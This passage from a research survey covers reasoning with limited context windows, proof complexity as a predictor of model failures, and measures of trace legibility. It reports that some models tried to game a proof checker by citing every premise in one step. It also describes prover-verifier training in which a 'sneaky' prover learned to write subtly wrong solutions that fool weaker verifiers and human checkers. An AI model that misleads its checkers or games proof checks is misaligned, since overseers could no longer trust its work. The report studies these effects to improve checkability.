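Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove which problems a transformer can solve in principle with a window of a given length. Constant bit size means that the number and precision of the transformer's parameters don't grow with the input. The transformer can write any amount of text before answering, but each new token can depend only on the last s(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input and s(n) is at least n. Such transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory of order s(n). The window therefore has to grow with the memory a problem needs, not with the number of steps.

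The short half of the proof shows that a computer can simulate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens. At each step, the computer calculates the next token using memory on the order of s(n), adds that token to the list, deletes the oldest one and erases its intermediate calculations.

For the other half, a transformer must simulate a computer with a memory of s(n) symbols. Li and Wang treat the window as a queue, since the oldest token drops out when a new one arrives. They use a machine that Emil Post described in 1936, which reads the symbol at the front of a queue and adds a symbol at the back. It can compute anything that a Turing machine can. In the transformer, attention fetches the oldest token in the window, the newest token records the machine's current state, and the rest of the layer looks up what to write next.

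For example, suppose a model counts in binary with a window of four tokens, one for each digit, with the lowest digit first, so that 11 is written 1101. Each token also records whether there is a carry and whether its digit is the lowest. To add one, the model goes through the digits in order and writes 0, 0, 1 and 1. The window now contains 0011, which is 12, and the old digits have dropped out. The next four tokens give 13. With a window of 20 tokens, a model could count past a million in a trace about 21 million tokens long.

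Imitating a computation of t steps in memory s can take on the order of t × s tokens, because the model may have to cycle through the whole queue to reach the symbol it needs. The theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

### Erasing finished work

A sliding window drops the oldest tokens, whether or not the model still needs them. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, instead train a model to mark work it no longer needs. The model writes one marker at the start of a subtask, another between the intermediate steps and the result, and a third after the result. Software then deletes the intermediate steps and all three markers and keeps the result. A subtask can contain smaller subtasks.

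Erasing suits backtracking search, which tries values for a formula's variables one at a time (see the section on proof space). Once a branch fails, the model needs to keep only the fact that it failed, so the text it keeps grows much more slowly than the number of branches. For formulas with ten variables, erasing cut the longest context from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. For a harder kind of formula that includes "for all" and "there exists", the longest context fell from 151,661 tokens to 649.

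Yang and colleagues trained small transformers with windows of 2,048 tokens. On the first kind of formula, with ten variables, the model was right 50% of the time without erasing, no better than guessing, and 100% of the time with erasing. They also tried Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in each of five houses and who owns the fish. Erasing raised the accuracy of a model with only 25 million parameters from 25% to 97%. The training traces came from programs that already marked what to erase, so these results don't show that a model could decide for itself what to erase.

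They also prove that a transformer that can erase its work can imitate any computation of T steps in memory S, using order T tokens and a context of order S. The model writes one token for each step of the computation. From time to time it writes a summary of the computation's memory, and the software erases everything before the summary. Summarizing after every step would take order T × S tokens, so the model waits until the text is more than twice as long as the summary would be. The summaries then total at most about as many tokens as the steps, which keeps the overall count at order T.

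This is faster than the queue, but Li and Wang point out that the transformer's bit size has to grow with the input. Either method lets a transformer with a window of polynomial length solve every problem solvable in polynomial memory. Without erasing or sliding, the whole trace has to fit in the window, so the transformer can solve only problems that take polynomial time. Most researchers believe this class is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

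### Reasoning in chunks

Two other methods limit the context of ordinary reasoning models. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, Delethink, which usually splits the reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. When the model fills a chunk, the software starts a fresh context with only the question, the first hundred tokens of the trace (which may include a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the software resets the context again. After five chunks, the trace is 24,000 tokens long, but the model has never had more than about 8,000 of them in its context at once.

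Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It matched or beat a copy trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. After further training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, it solved 49% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, and its traces averaged 36,000 tokens.

The second method, *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), lets the model decide when to stop and write a summary. The next round starts with only the question and that summary. The model first learned the format from examples with at most 6,000 tokens of reasoning per round and summaries of at most 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then rewarded right answers reached within five rounds.

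The first two rows of the table come from the Delethink experiments and the last two from InftyThink+. Both used the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but the two pairs of rows are not directly comparable.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in view, no further training | 29.3% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| Delethink, no further training | 37.2% | 29.5% | 34.6% |
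| Whole trace in view, after reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| InftyThink+, after reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 35.8% | 37.5% |

The model did better with less text in view even without being trained to work that way. Some of the gain probably comes from reasoning for longer. On the 2024 AIME, traces averaged about 23,000 tokens with InftyThink+ and 18,000 with the whole trace in view. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that Delethink also lengthens reasoning, because a model with a nearly empty context is less likely to stop. The advantage was smaller in a larger model. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% on the 2024 AIME with Delethink and 68.9% with the whole trace in view, and the two scores were almost equal on the 2025 AIME.

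Chunks of 2,000 tokens were too short for models without further training, which almost never finished within their limit. How much text a model needs also depends on the task. Solving a crossword requires remembering every word already filled in, and the carried text may not contain them all. Two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, did about as well with Delethink as without it on 7 × 7 crosswords, but worse on 14 × 14 ones.

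### A window of a few hundred tokens

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, tried much shorter windows, letting two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, attend only to the question and the most recent part of the trace. They used 192 test problems each from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
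|---|---|---|---|
| Window in which Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its accuracy | 70 tokens | 400 tokens | 900 tokens |
| Window in which Qwen3-32B kept 75% of its accuracy | 40 tokens | 400 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Typical length of a correct trace, at least | 992 tokens | 4,027 tokens | 6,054 tokens |
| Accuracy kept by Qwen3-14B with random earlier tokens instead | 0% | 2% | 27% |

All of these windows are shorter than 15% of the trace. With a window of about a tenth of the trace, both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, the larger model kept 80% and the smaller one 65%.

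The last row of the table is a control in which the model was given the same number of tokens, scattered at random through the trace. Its accuracy collapsed, so the recent tokens clearly matter. But a model can hardly finish a sentence without the last few words it wrote, so this comparison is little help in judging how much the older text contributes.

Nadgir and colleagues also suggest why models might learn to reason this way. If each token depends only on the last few, a trace is like a route through a road network, where each junction is a short stretch of text and each road is a possible next token. A model that has learned every road can follow routes it has never seen. They prove that the number of random routes needed to cover all but a share ε of the possible routes is at most the number of roads divided by ε. A network with 1,000 roads might have billions of routes, but 20,000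 examples would on average cover 95% of them. In experiments on artificial networks, small transformers learned over 95% of the routes, and in the most extreme case they had trained on only about one in every hundred billion.

### Restating where things stand

A model can make its recent text more useful by regularly writing down the current state of the problem. To test this, Nadgir and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy wrote out the new equation after every operation, so it followed "subtract 10 from both sides" with −4(2x + 13) = −132. Another listed the operations and then gave the answer, without writing the equations in between. Others restated the equation after every two to seven operations.

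The copy of the model that restated the equation every time got 97.3% of the answers right, while the copy that never restated it got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a copy trained to answer with no working.

The researchers then used software to replace the model's next operation at random points with another, such as adding 5 to both sides. The substitute operation doesn't change the solution, but a model that works step by step has to undo it. With one operation in five replaced, the copy that restated every equation solved 333 of 1,000 problems, and the copy that never restated them solved 473.

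The second copy was harder to throw off because its answers depended less on what it had written. Even without interference, 16.6% of its right answers came after a list of operations that didn't lead to them, and with interference the share rose to as much as 35%. For the copy that restated every equation, the share never exceeded 3%. That copy's written steps were much better evidence of how it reached its answers, but it also tended to carry a mistake in one equation into the next. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the copy usually solved that equation and ignored everything before it. Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing out the state at moderate intervals to balance accuracy and robustness.

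There was a similar gain in accuracy on stories about where people believe objects are. In a simple example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a bag and leaves the room, Julia moves it to a pouch, and the model has to say where Nicholas will look for it. The test stories had 20 actions and several objects. A copy of the model that restated the relevant people's whereabouts and beliefs after every sentence got 86.6% right. Another copy, which described only what each sentence had changed, got 43.8% right. Its traces were about three-quarters as long, so extra length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

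### Can information travel further than the window?

The results with very short windows may understate how much earlier text the model uses, because information from outside a token's window can reach it through earlier layers. Suppose a transformer has two layers and a window of three tokens. In the second layer, token 5 can draw on the first layer's results for tokens 3, 4 and 5. But the result for token 3 includes information from tokens 1 and 2, so those tokens can influence token 5 even though they are outside its window.

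Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, show that with L layers and a window of w tokens, a token can depend on L(w − 1) + 1 positions. With 40 layers and a window of 70 tokens, it can depend on 2,761 positions, more than twice the length of a typical GSM8K trace. A token can depend on text outside the window only if the software keeps each layer's results for earlier tokens and reuses them, as it normally does to save time. Nadgir and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated these results from the visible text alone, so the models may have received information from older parts of the trace, although the experiment doesn't show that they used it.

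Delethink avoids this problem. At the end of each chunk, the software discards all the stored results and the model reads the carried text afresh, so only text can pass to the next chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues point out this difference. Their results are good evidence that a model can do without most of its earlier trace, but their experiments usually carried thousands of tokens forward, and performance suffered badly with short chunks. Nobody has shown that a model could go on reasoning with only 70 or 400 tokens of earlier text and no earlier stored results.

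Li and Wang's theorem still holds despite the objection, because in a transformer of constant bit size the stored results take up a fixed amount of memory per token, so the total is still of order s(n). In practice, though, a model stores far more information about a token than the token itself contains, so it can use much more memory than the length of the window in words suggests.

### Tasks that need a long trace

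A problem that needs little memory can still need a long trace. To decide whether a list contains more ones than zeros, a model can keep a single number, the running tally, but it still has to process every item. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list.

The proof uses a simplified description of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Wherever the text is split in two, only two things can pass from the first part to the second when the model produces a token. One is a summary of a few bits, computed from the first part alone. The other is a few tokens, which can come from anywhere in the first part and are selected according to what the second part contains. The limits on both stay the same however long the text is.

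A one-bit summary of the first part of a list is enough to work out whether the whole list has an odd or even number of ones, since it can record whether the count so far is odd or even. One bit isn't enough to work out whether ones are in the majority, because the lead of ones over zeros in the first part could be almost any number. If there are more possible leads than summaries, two first parts with different leads must share a summary. Tomlinson and colleagues add decoy tokens to both, chosen so that the model fetches the decoys and gets the same information from each. It then writes the same trace and answer for both, although for some second part the correct answers differ. A longer trace gives the model more chances to fetch tokens and so requires more decoys, but the list has room for enough of them unless the trace is about as long as the list.

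They prove similar bounds for two other tasks. One is to decide whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, make a multiple of a given number. The other is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, and for this task the trace has to grow with the number of links. Some tasks that are too hard to answer in one step can be done with a shorter trace. For example, if each entry in a table gives the position of the next entry to read, the trace only has to grow with the number of entries the model follows.

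On the three tasks with linear bounds, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers set the limit on reasoning tokens too low. The models often used many more tokens than the bounds require, so their traces could probably be shorter, but only by a constant factor if the BAPO description is right.

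### The writer's memory and the checker's work

Continuing a trace is easier than checking it, so a model may be able to continue from its last 400 tokens even if a verifier can't check the trace 400 tokens at a time. A model that has written "the total so far is $143" can go on adding without the earlier prices, but a verifier that sees only this line can't tell whether $143 is right. The verifier has to start at the beginning and check every change to the total. This may take little memory, but only if someone has kept the whole trace and the model has written down everything it relied on.

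Even then, checking may take an enormous amount of work. A verifier that knows the rule can easily check each token of the binary counter, but there are 21 million of them. Similarly, a proof can become exponentially longer when its proof space is too limited. A window of 400 tokens is also a lot for a person, whose working memory holds only a few items.

The trace may also leave out most of the computation. Zhou and Lu describe a transformer that runs the same layers L times before writing each token. In theory, this makes both the window and the trace L times shorter than in a comparable transformer without the loop. The reader then sees only every Lth step, which makes the trace harder to check, just as when a model skips steps.

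A model's notes may also be more useful to the model itself than to other readers. Before reinforcement learning, InftyThink+ got 32.4% right on the 2024 AIME when a different model wrote its summaries and 29.5% when it wrote its own. After reinforcement learning, it got 48.4% with the other model's summaries and 50.9% with its own. Yan and colleagues also gave InftyThink+'s summaries to the original DeepSeek model, which was less successful at continuing from them. The original model hadn't been trained to work from summaries, so this doesn't prove that they were hard to follow. But the reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers and, in one version, fewer rounds, so it didn't encourage summaries that others could follow.

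## Does proof complexity predict which problems models fail on?

A model that reasons in writing works somewhat like a prover at a blackboard. If models had the same limits as resolution, they should fail on formulas that have only very long or very wide refutations but solve similar formulas that have short ones. Several groups tested such predictions in 2026.

The prediction could fail because a model can use arguments that resolution lacks. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) worked out which steps every proof of a problem must contain under a given set of rules. Adding rules can make some of these steps avoidable but cannot make any other steps necessary. In one well-known set of logic problems, the problems labelled as five steps deep had only about two unavoidable steps on average.

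### Pigeons and handshakes

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The two most famous families of hard unsatisfiable formulas are easy to describe in words.

The pigeonhole formula for four pigeons and three holes has 12 variables, such as "pigeon 2 is in hole 3". Four clauses each require one pigeon to be in a hole, and 18 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. Resolution refutations of pigeonhole formulas are so long because resolution cannot count.

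Tseitin formulas are based on whether counts are odd or even. Suppose guests at a party report whether they shook an odd or an even number of hands. Each handshake is counted twice, once by each guest involved, so the counts must add up to an even number. If exactly three guests report "odd", someone is wrong. A Tseitin formula has a variable for each pair of guests who might have shaken hands, and clauses that state each guest's report. If a guest might have shaken hands with three others, the report takes four clauses, each ruling out one combination of handshakes.

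The length of the shortest refutation depends on which guests know each other. In a ladder, the guests stand in two rows and know only the people beside and opposite them. A prover can work along the rows. Only a few pairs of acquaintances link the finished part to the rest, and the prover needs to remember only whether an odd or even number of those pairs shook hands. In an expander, any split of the party into two large groups leaves many pairs of acquaintances linking them. Stating whether an odd or even number of k pairs shook hands takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses, so the prover has far too much to write, and every refutation is exponentially long.

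Which formulas are hard can depend on the proof system. *MaxSAT Resolution and Subcube Sums* (2020) describes a system with short proofs for pigeonhole formulas but not for Tseitin formulas on expanders.

### Comparing models with a solver

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, proposed using proof complexity to explain models' failures on unsatisfiable formulas. They compared Tseitin formulas built on different kinds of graph and found large differences in difficulty, even between families with the same number of clauses. However, Verma (2026) points out in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* that the families also differed in number of variables, input length and clause width. Any of these differences could have made some families harder for a model.

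Verma's own experiment controls for more of these differences, especially density, the number of clauses per variable. Random formulas are hardest for solvers around a particular density, so a model that reacted only to density could seem to be struggling with hard proofs. Verma used expander and ladder formulas with nearly the same density, about 2.67, and at most three literals per clause. The expander formulas were harder for the SAT solver Glucose, which reached 51 times as many dead ends on them as on the ladder formulas, on average, at about 60 variables.

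Three models then judged whether smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables, were satisfiable. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander (long refutations) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder (short refutations) | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas only) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
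| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two models did better on the ladders, as the theory predicts, but Llama 4 did much worse on them. Across all three models, the ladders' advantage was 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The models also did badly on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose.

These percentages are a poor measure of reasoning, though. Every expander and ladder formula is unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on both. The difference between 18% and 38% may reflect only how readily Llama 3.3 gives that answer.

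Another of Verma's tests shows how much a model's answer can depend on the way a formula is written. It used five pigeonhole formulas and 15 altered versions of each, with the variables renamed and the clauses and the literals within them reordered. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest refutation. Llama 3.3 judged all five originals correctly but only 6.7% of the altered versions. Llama 4 judged none of the originals correctly and 6.7% of the altered versions.

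Planning puzzles show a similar effect. Juran and colleagues confirmed that Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, has exactly the same structure as a version with the words changed. Models that predate OpenAI's o1 solved up to 62.6% of the original puzzles but under 5% of the renamed ones.

Verma's experiment is a weak test of the theory because the formulas were small. On formulas with 12 to 24 variables, Glucose reached only about three and a half times as many dead ends on the expanders as on the ladders, so the exponential growth had barely begun. Larger formulas would have separated the families better, but the models' accuracy was already approaching a floor. None of the three models was a frontier model, and Verma excluded a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, because it gave no usable verdict on 78% of the formulas.

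Verma also looked at how much a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote about each formula. It typically used about 8,400 tokens on the expanders and 10,000 on the ladders. On larger formulas it used more on the expanders, but the difference could have been due to chance. In contrast, *SMTrap* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro generally wrote more on puzzles where a solver hit more dead ends. Size alone can produce such a correlation. Nemotron's output on expanders correlated with the solver's effort at 0.33, but the correlation fell to −0.01 once Verma controlled for the formulas' length.

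### Pairs that differ by one edit

A better yes-or-no test has to detect when a model favours one answer, as Llama3-70B did in *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026). It correctly classified 53% of the hard satisfiable formulas but only 16% of the hard unsatisfiable ones, and most of its errors on the unsatisfiable formulas came from calling them satisfiable.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested models on pairs of formulas that differ by a single edit, such as adding a "not" to one variable. One formula is satisfiable and the other isn't, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but no pairs, and flipping a coin gets 25% of pairs right on average.

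The test covered 12 models, with 70 pairs at each size. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, though only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished. Most models without reasoning training were already below 20% at 25 variables.

These formulas had three variables per clause. GPT-5 did much better when each clause had only two, and it still did well at 50 variables. Proof complexity predicts this difference. Resolving two clauses of width two never produces a wider clause, so a refutation can't get very long. But formulas with two variables per clause are also shorter, and a simple, fast method solves them, so the result doesn't show that proof length is the cause.

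### Easy proofs that are too long

Proof complexity measures the length of a proof relative to the size of the problem. A model has to work through every step, so a proof that is short by this measure may still be too long for the model.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested this with facts and rules written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model had to say whether a statement was provable. Only one rule could establish each kind of statement, so there were no alternatives to explore. An ordinary Prolog program solved even the largest problems in half a second.

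All eight models did well when the chain of rules was short. Beyond a depth of 10, most models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20. The bias here was in the opposite direction, with many models answering "unprovable" more often as the problems grew.

The deeper problems also had much longer texts, up to about 62,000 tokens. To separate the effects of depth and length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same texts of roughly 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 with texts of 133 tokens, so both depth and length made the problems harder.

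Even the correct verdicts were often badly supported. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements unprovable, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact for only 34 of them. For 21 others, it listed provable facts as missing.

### Writing the proof

Requiring a proof removes the benefit of a lucky guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduces ProofGrid, in which models write and check proofs in a very simple formal language. In the part with pigeonhole and Tseitin problems, each step states a conclusion and cites at most five earlier lines, and a SAT solver checks that the conclusion follows from those lines. Before this limit was introduced, OpenAI's models tried to cite all the premises at once and "prove" the goal in one line.

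Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept the 300 problems small. Each has a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, and most have one of fewer than 150. The best scores for writing proofs were 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.2, after software had repaired minor mistakes in notation.

Scores depended heavily on the kind of problem. The strongest models mostly did very well on pebbling problems, but Tseitin problems and a variant of the pigeonhole problems were much harder. The hardest were subset-cardinality problems, where no model reached 40%. In these, one must select links between two groups of points so that each point on the left has at least half of its links selected and each point on the right has at most half. This is impossible because the left group requires more selected links in total than the right group allows. As with the handshakes, the contradiction appears only when one adds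 up the whole system.

This fits the theory better than Verma's results do. Models had the most trouble with counting and parity, which are also hard for resolution, and the easier families often had larger formulas, so size doesn't explain the ranking. But the families differ in many ways besides the length of their shortest proofs, and ProofGrid has no matched comparison like the one between expanders and ladders.

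Models can also find arguments that a resolution prover would miss. In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the abstract formulas as a description of a graph. In one, it found four points that were all linked to one another, so with only three colours, two linked points would have to share a colour. It used this observation to plan its formal proof.

The pebbling problems are the closest to the theorems on proof space. In the harder kind, tasks form a pyramid, and each task above the bottom row depends on the two below it. Every task can be done in two ways, and the model must prove that the top one can be done. Trying every combination takes exponentially many steps, but a prover can go up row by row, showing that each task can be done in at least one of the two ways. Most of the strongest models managed this. The pyramids had at most ten levels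 above the bottom row, and a pyramid that size needs only 12 pebbles, so these results don't show that models can cope with proofs that need a lot of memory.

### Checking a finished proof

ProofGrid also gave models 300 finished proofs from the same families. Of these proofs, 53 contained an error, and the model had to identify the faulty step.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok-4 |
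|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | 72% | 53% | 44% | 48% |
| Checking, all proofs | 96% | 84% | 93% | 86% |
| Checking, flawed proofs only | 88% | 64% | 75% | 60% |

The middle row overstates how well the models check proofs, because accepting every proof would score 82%. The last row is a better guide, and all four models still did better there than at writing proofs.

The ranking of the families by difficulty changed too. Most families were easy for the strongest models to check, including some that had been hard for them to prove. The main exception was the De Bruijn problems, which are about an odd number of statements arranged in a ring. Suppose that if any two neighbours are both true or both false, then every statement is true. It follows that every statement is true, because an odd ring must contain two neighbours that match. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote correct proofs for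 all of these problems, but this family was the hardest to check. However, the checking test used larger rings, and some of the proofs had several hundred steps with very long formulas.

So a problem can be hard to solve while its solution is easy to check. Legibility depends directly only on the checking, because a reader who has the trace doesn't need to find the argument again. The trace also doesn't have to use resolution. For example, two sentences using the handshake lemma are enough to refute a Tseitin formula.

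When Arkoudas and Batzoglou left out the De Bruijn problems, the accuracy of the 12 best models depended only weakly on proof length, for proofs of up to about 150 steps.

They also took one faulty step from each proof that a model had gotten wrong through a logical error, and asked the same model whether the step's conclusion followed. All nine models tested recognised every mistake. GPT-5.2, for example, had inferred A from "B or A" in the middle of a proof, but rejected the same inference when shown it alone. The models could evidently judge these steps when they had only a few lines to consider.

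Researchers could also use ProofGrid to test the role of memory directly. Every step names its premises, so a program could compute each proof's peak and cumulative memory load, then compare both with how often models miss the error.

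## How is the legibility of traces measured now, and do the measures agree?

Researchers usually measure a trace's legibility by giving it to a reader, either a person or a model, and recording how well the reader does at some task. They rarely count anything in the argument itself. The reader may rate the text, complete it, check it under time pressure, or pick out the steps that mattered. A trace can score well on one task and badly on another.

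### Rating the text

Emmons and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign the legibility and coverage scores mentioned in the first section. Coverage also runs from 0 to 4. A trace of filler words gets 0, and a complete proof in any language gets 4.

They score a trace only if the task was hard and the answer was right. On an easy task, the model may not have needed the trace. When a model fails, its trace may be muddled just because the problem was too hard.

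Emmons and colleagues tested the rater by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score but often left the legibility score unchanged.

They then scored five reasoning models from 2025. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. Every trace scored at least 2 out of 4 for legibility. Traces lost marks for returning repeatedly to the same points, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. GPT-OSS-120B lost coverage marks when its final answer appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

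A developer could use scores this close to the maximum to notice if a new model's traces suddenly became unreadable, but the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. The rater is also a strong model, which may rate a trace as easy to follow when a weaker reader could not follow it.

### Finishing the trace

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use a larger model's trace. They gave a small model the opening of the trace, let it write up to 1,024 more tokens, and checked its answer. They then repeated this with longer openings. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over these lengths. If the small model fails until it has seen 60% of the steps and succeeds from then on, the trace scores about 40%.

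They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The small readers were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. To keep the comparison fair, they measured transfer only on problems that all the larger models had solved.

| Model | Right answers | Rank for shortness | Rank for transfer |
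|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer. The two most accurate models, both GPT-OSS, do rank lowest, but the next two by accuracy rank first and third. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer is weak, at −0.39, and the correlation calculated from the overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17.

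Length is more strongly related to transfer, with longer traces transferring better (a correlation of 0.68). This could be because they leave out less, but a model may also reach its answer halfway through a long trace and spend the rest checking it. A small reader could then copy the answer from any opening that runs past that point. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by excluding openings that already contained the answer, and the ranking stayed much the same (an average correlation of 0.84).

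They also measure how evenly the small model's first successes are spread over the length of the traces, so that a model can't do well on both measures by stating its answers in the first line. Models that scored well on one measure tended to score badly on the other.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the reader sees only a trace that has been cut short, without the problem, and has to guess the number it is leading to. For example, if a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and 36 / 2 in the afternoon, the reader should say 54. Hiding the problem stops a capable reader from ignoring the trace and working out the answer independently. There is also a score for self-legibility, but a model that had drifted into a private shorthand might still do well on it even if other readers could not follow the shorthand.

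### Does transfer help a checker?

Finishing an argument is a different task from finding a mistake in it, so Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether whole traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and changed the later steps to match.

In mathematics, traces from models with higher transfer scores were easier to judge, in that Phi-3-Mini was more often right when it rejected them. The correlation between transfer score and the share of rejections that were correct was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. After controlling for length, it fell to 0.84 for planted errors and 0.48 for natural ones.

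On the LSAT puzzles with planted errors, higher transfer scores were associated with fewer false alarms, but not with catching more errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small models didn't know enough science, and that clear working couldn't make up for this. All these correlations are based on about a dozen models, so one or two unusual models could change them a lot.

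Only two of the models also appear in the study by Emmons and colleagues, and the measures rank them differently. GPT-OSS-120B scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 on legibility, 99.7% against 99.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on coverage, 98.1% against 96.7%, and much higher on transfer. GPT-OSS-120B may write clear sentences but skip steps that a weaker reader needs, which would explain the difference. Two models are too few to show that coverage and transfer generally agree, and the two studies used different questions.

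### Training a model to be checkable

An older line of work measures legibility by how well a weak verifier can tell right solutions from wrong ones, and trains the prover, which writes the solutions, to make this easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The verifier, which scored the solutions, was from the GPT-4 family like the prover, but typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

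In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The prover then learns to write solutions that convince the verifier, producing correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier trains on these sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

The reward that worked best depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch:

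- If v is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is v.
- If v is positive but the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −v.
- If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A helpful prover therefore loses most by writing a wrong solution that looks very convincing.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of the sneaky solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a checker has to reread the question to find the mistake.

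For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get right answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on this prover's solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model.

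The game avoided this problem. By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those the model wrote before training. But the helpful prover's accuracy had improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions from round to round, though this finding comes from a pilot trial with design flaws.

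The verifier's strength relative to the prover also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was the same size as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

The legibility tax may not be the same for every kind of verifier. When Chen, Zhou and Zhang rewarded a model for steps that passed a formal prover (see the section on translation into logic), its accuracy rose slightly. The OpenAI experiment covered only school arithmetic, and its training method needed problems with known answers.

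Kirchner and colleagues define legibility without reference to how the prover reached its answer. One remedy they mention for the legibility tax is to let a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the verifier. But checking that proof would not check the model's reasoning.

### Which steps mattered?

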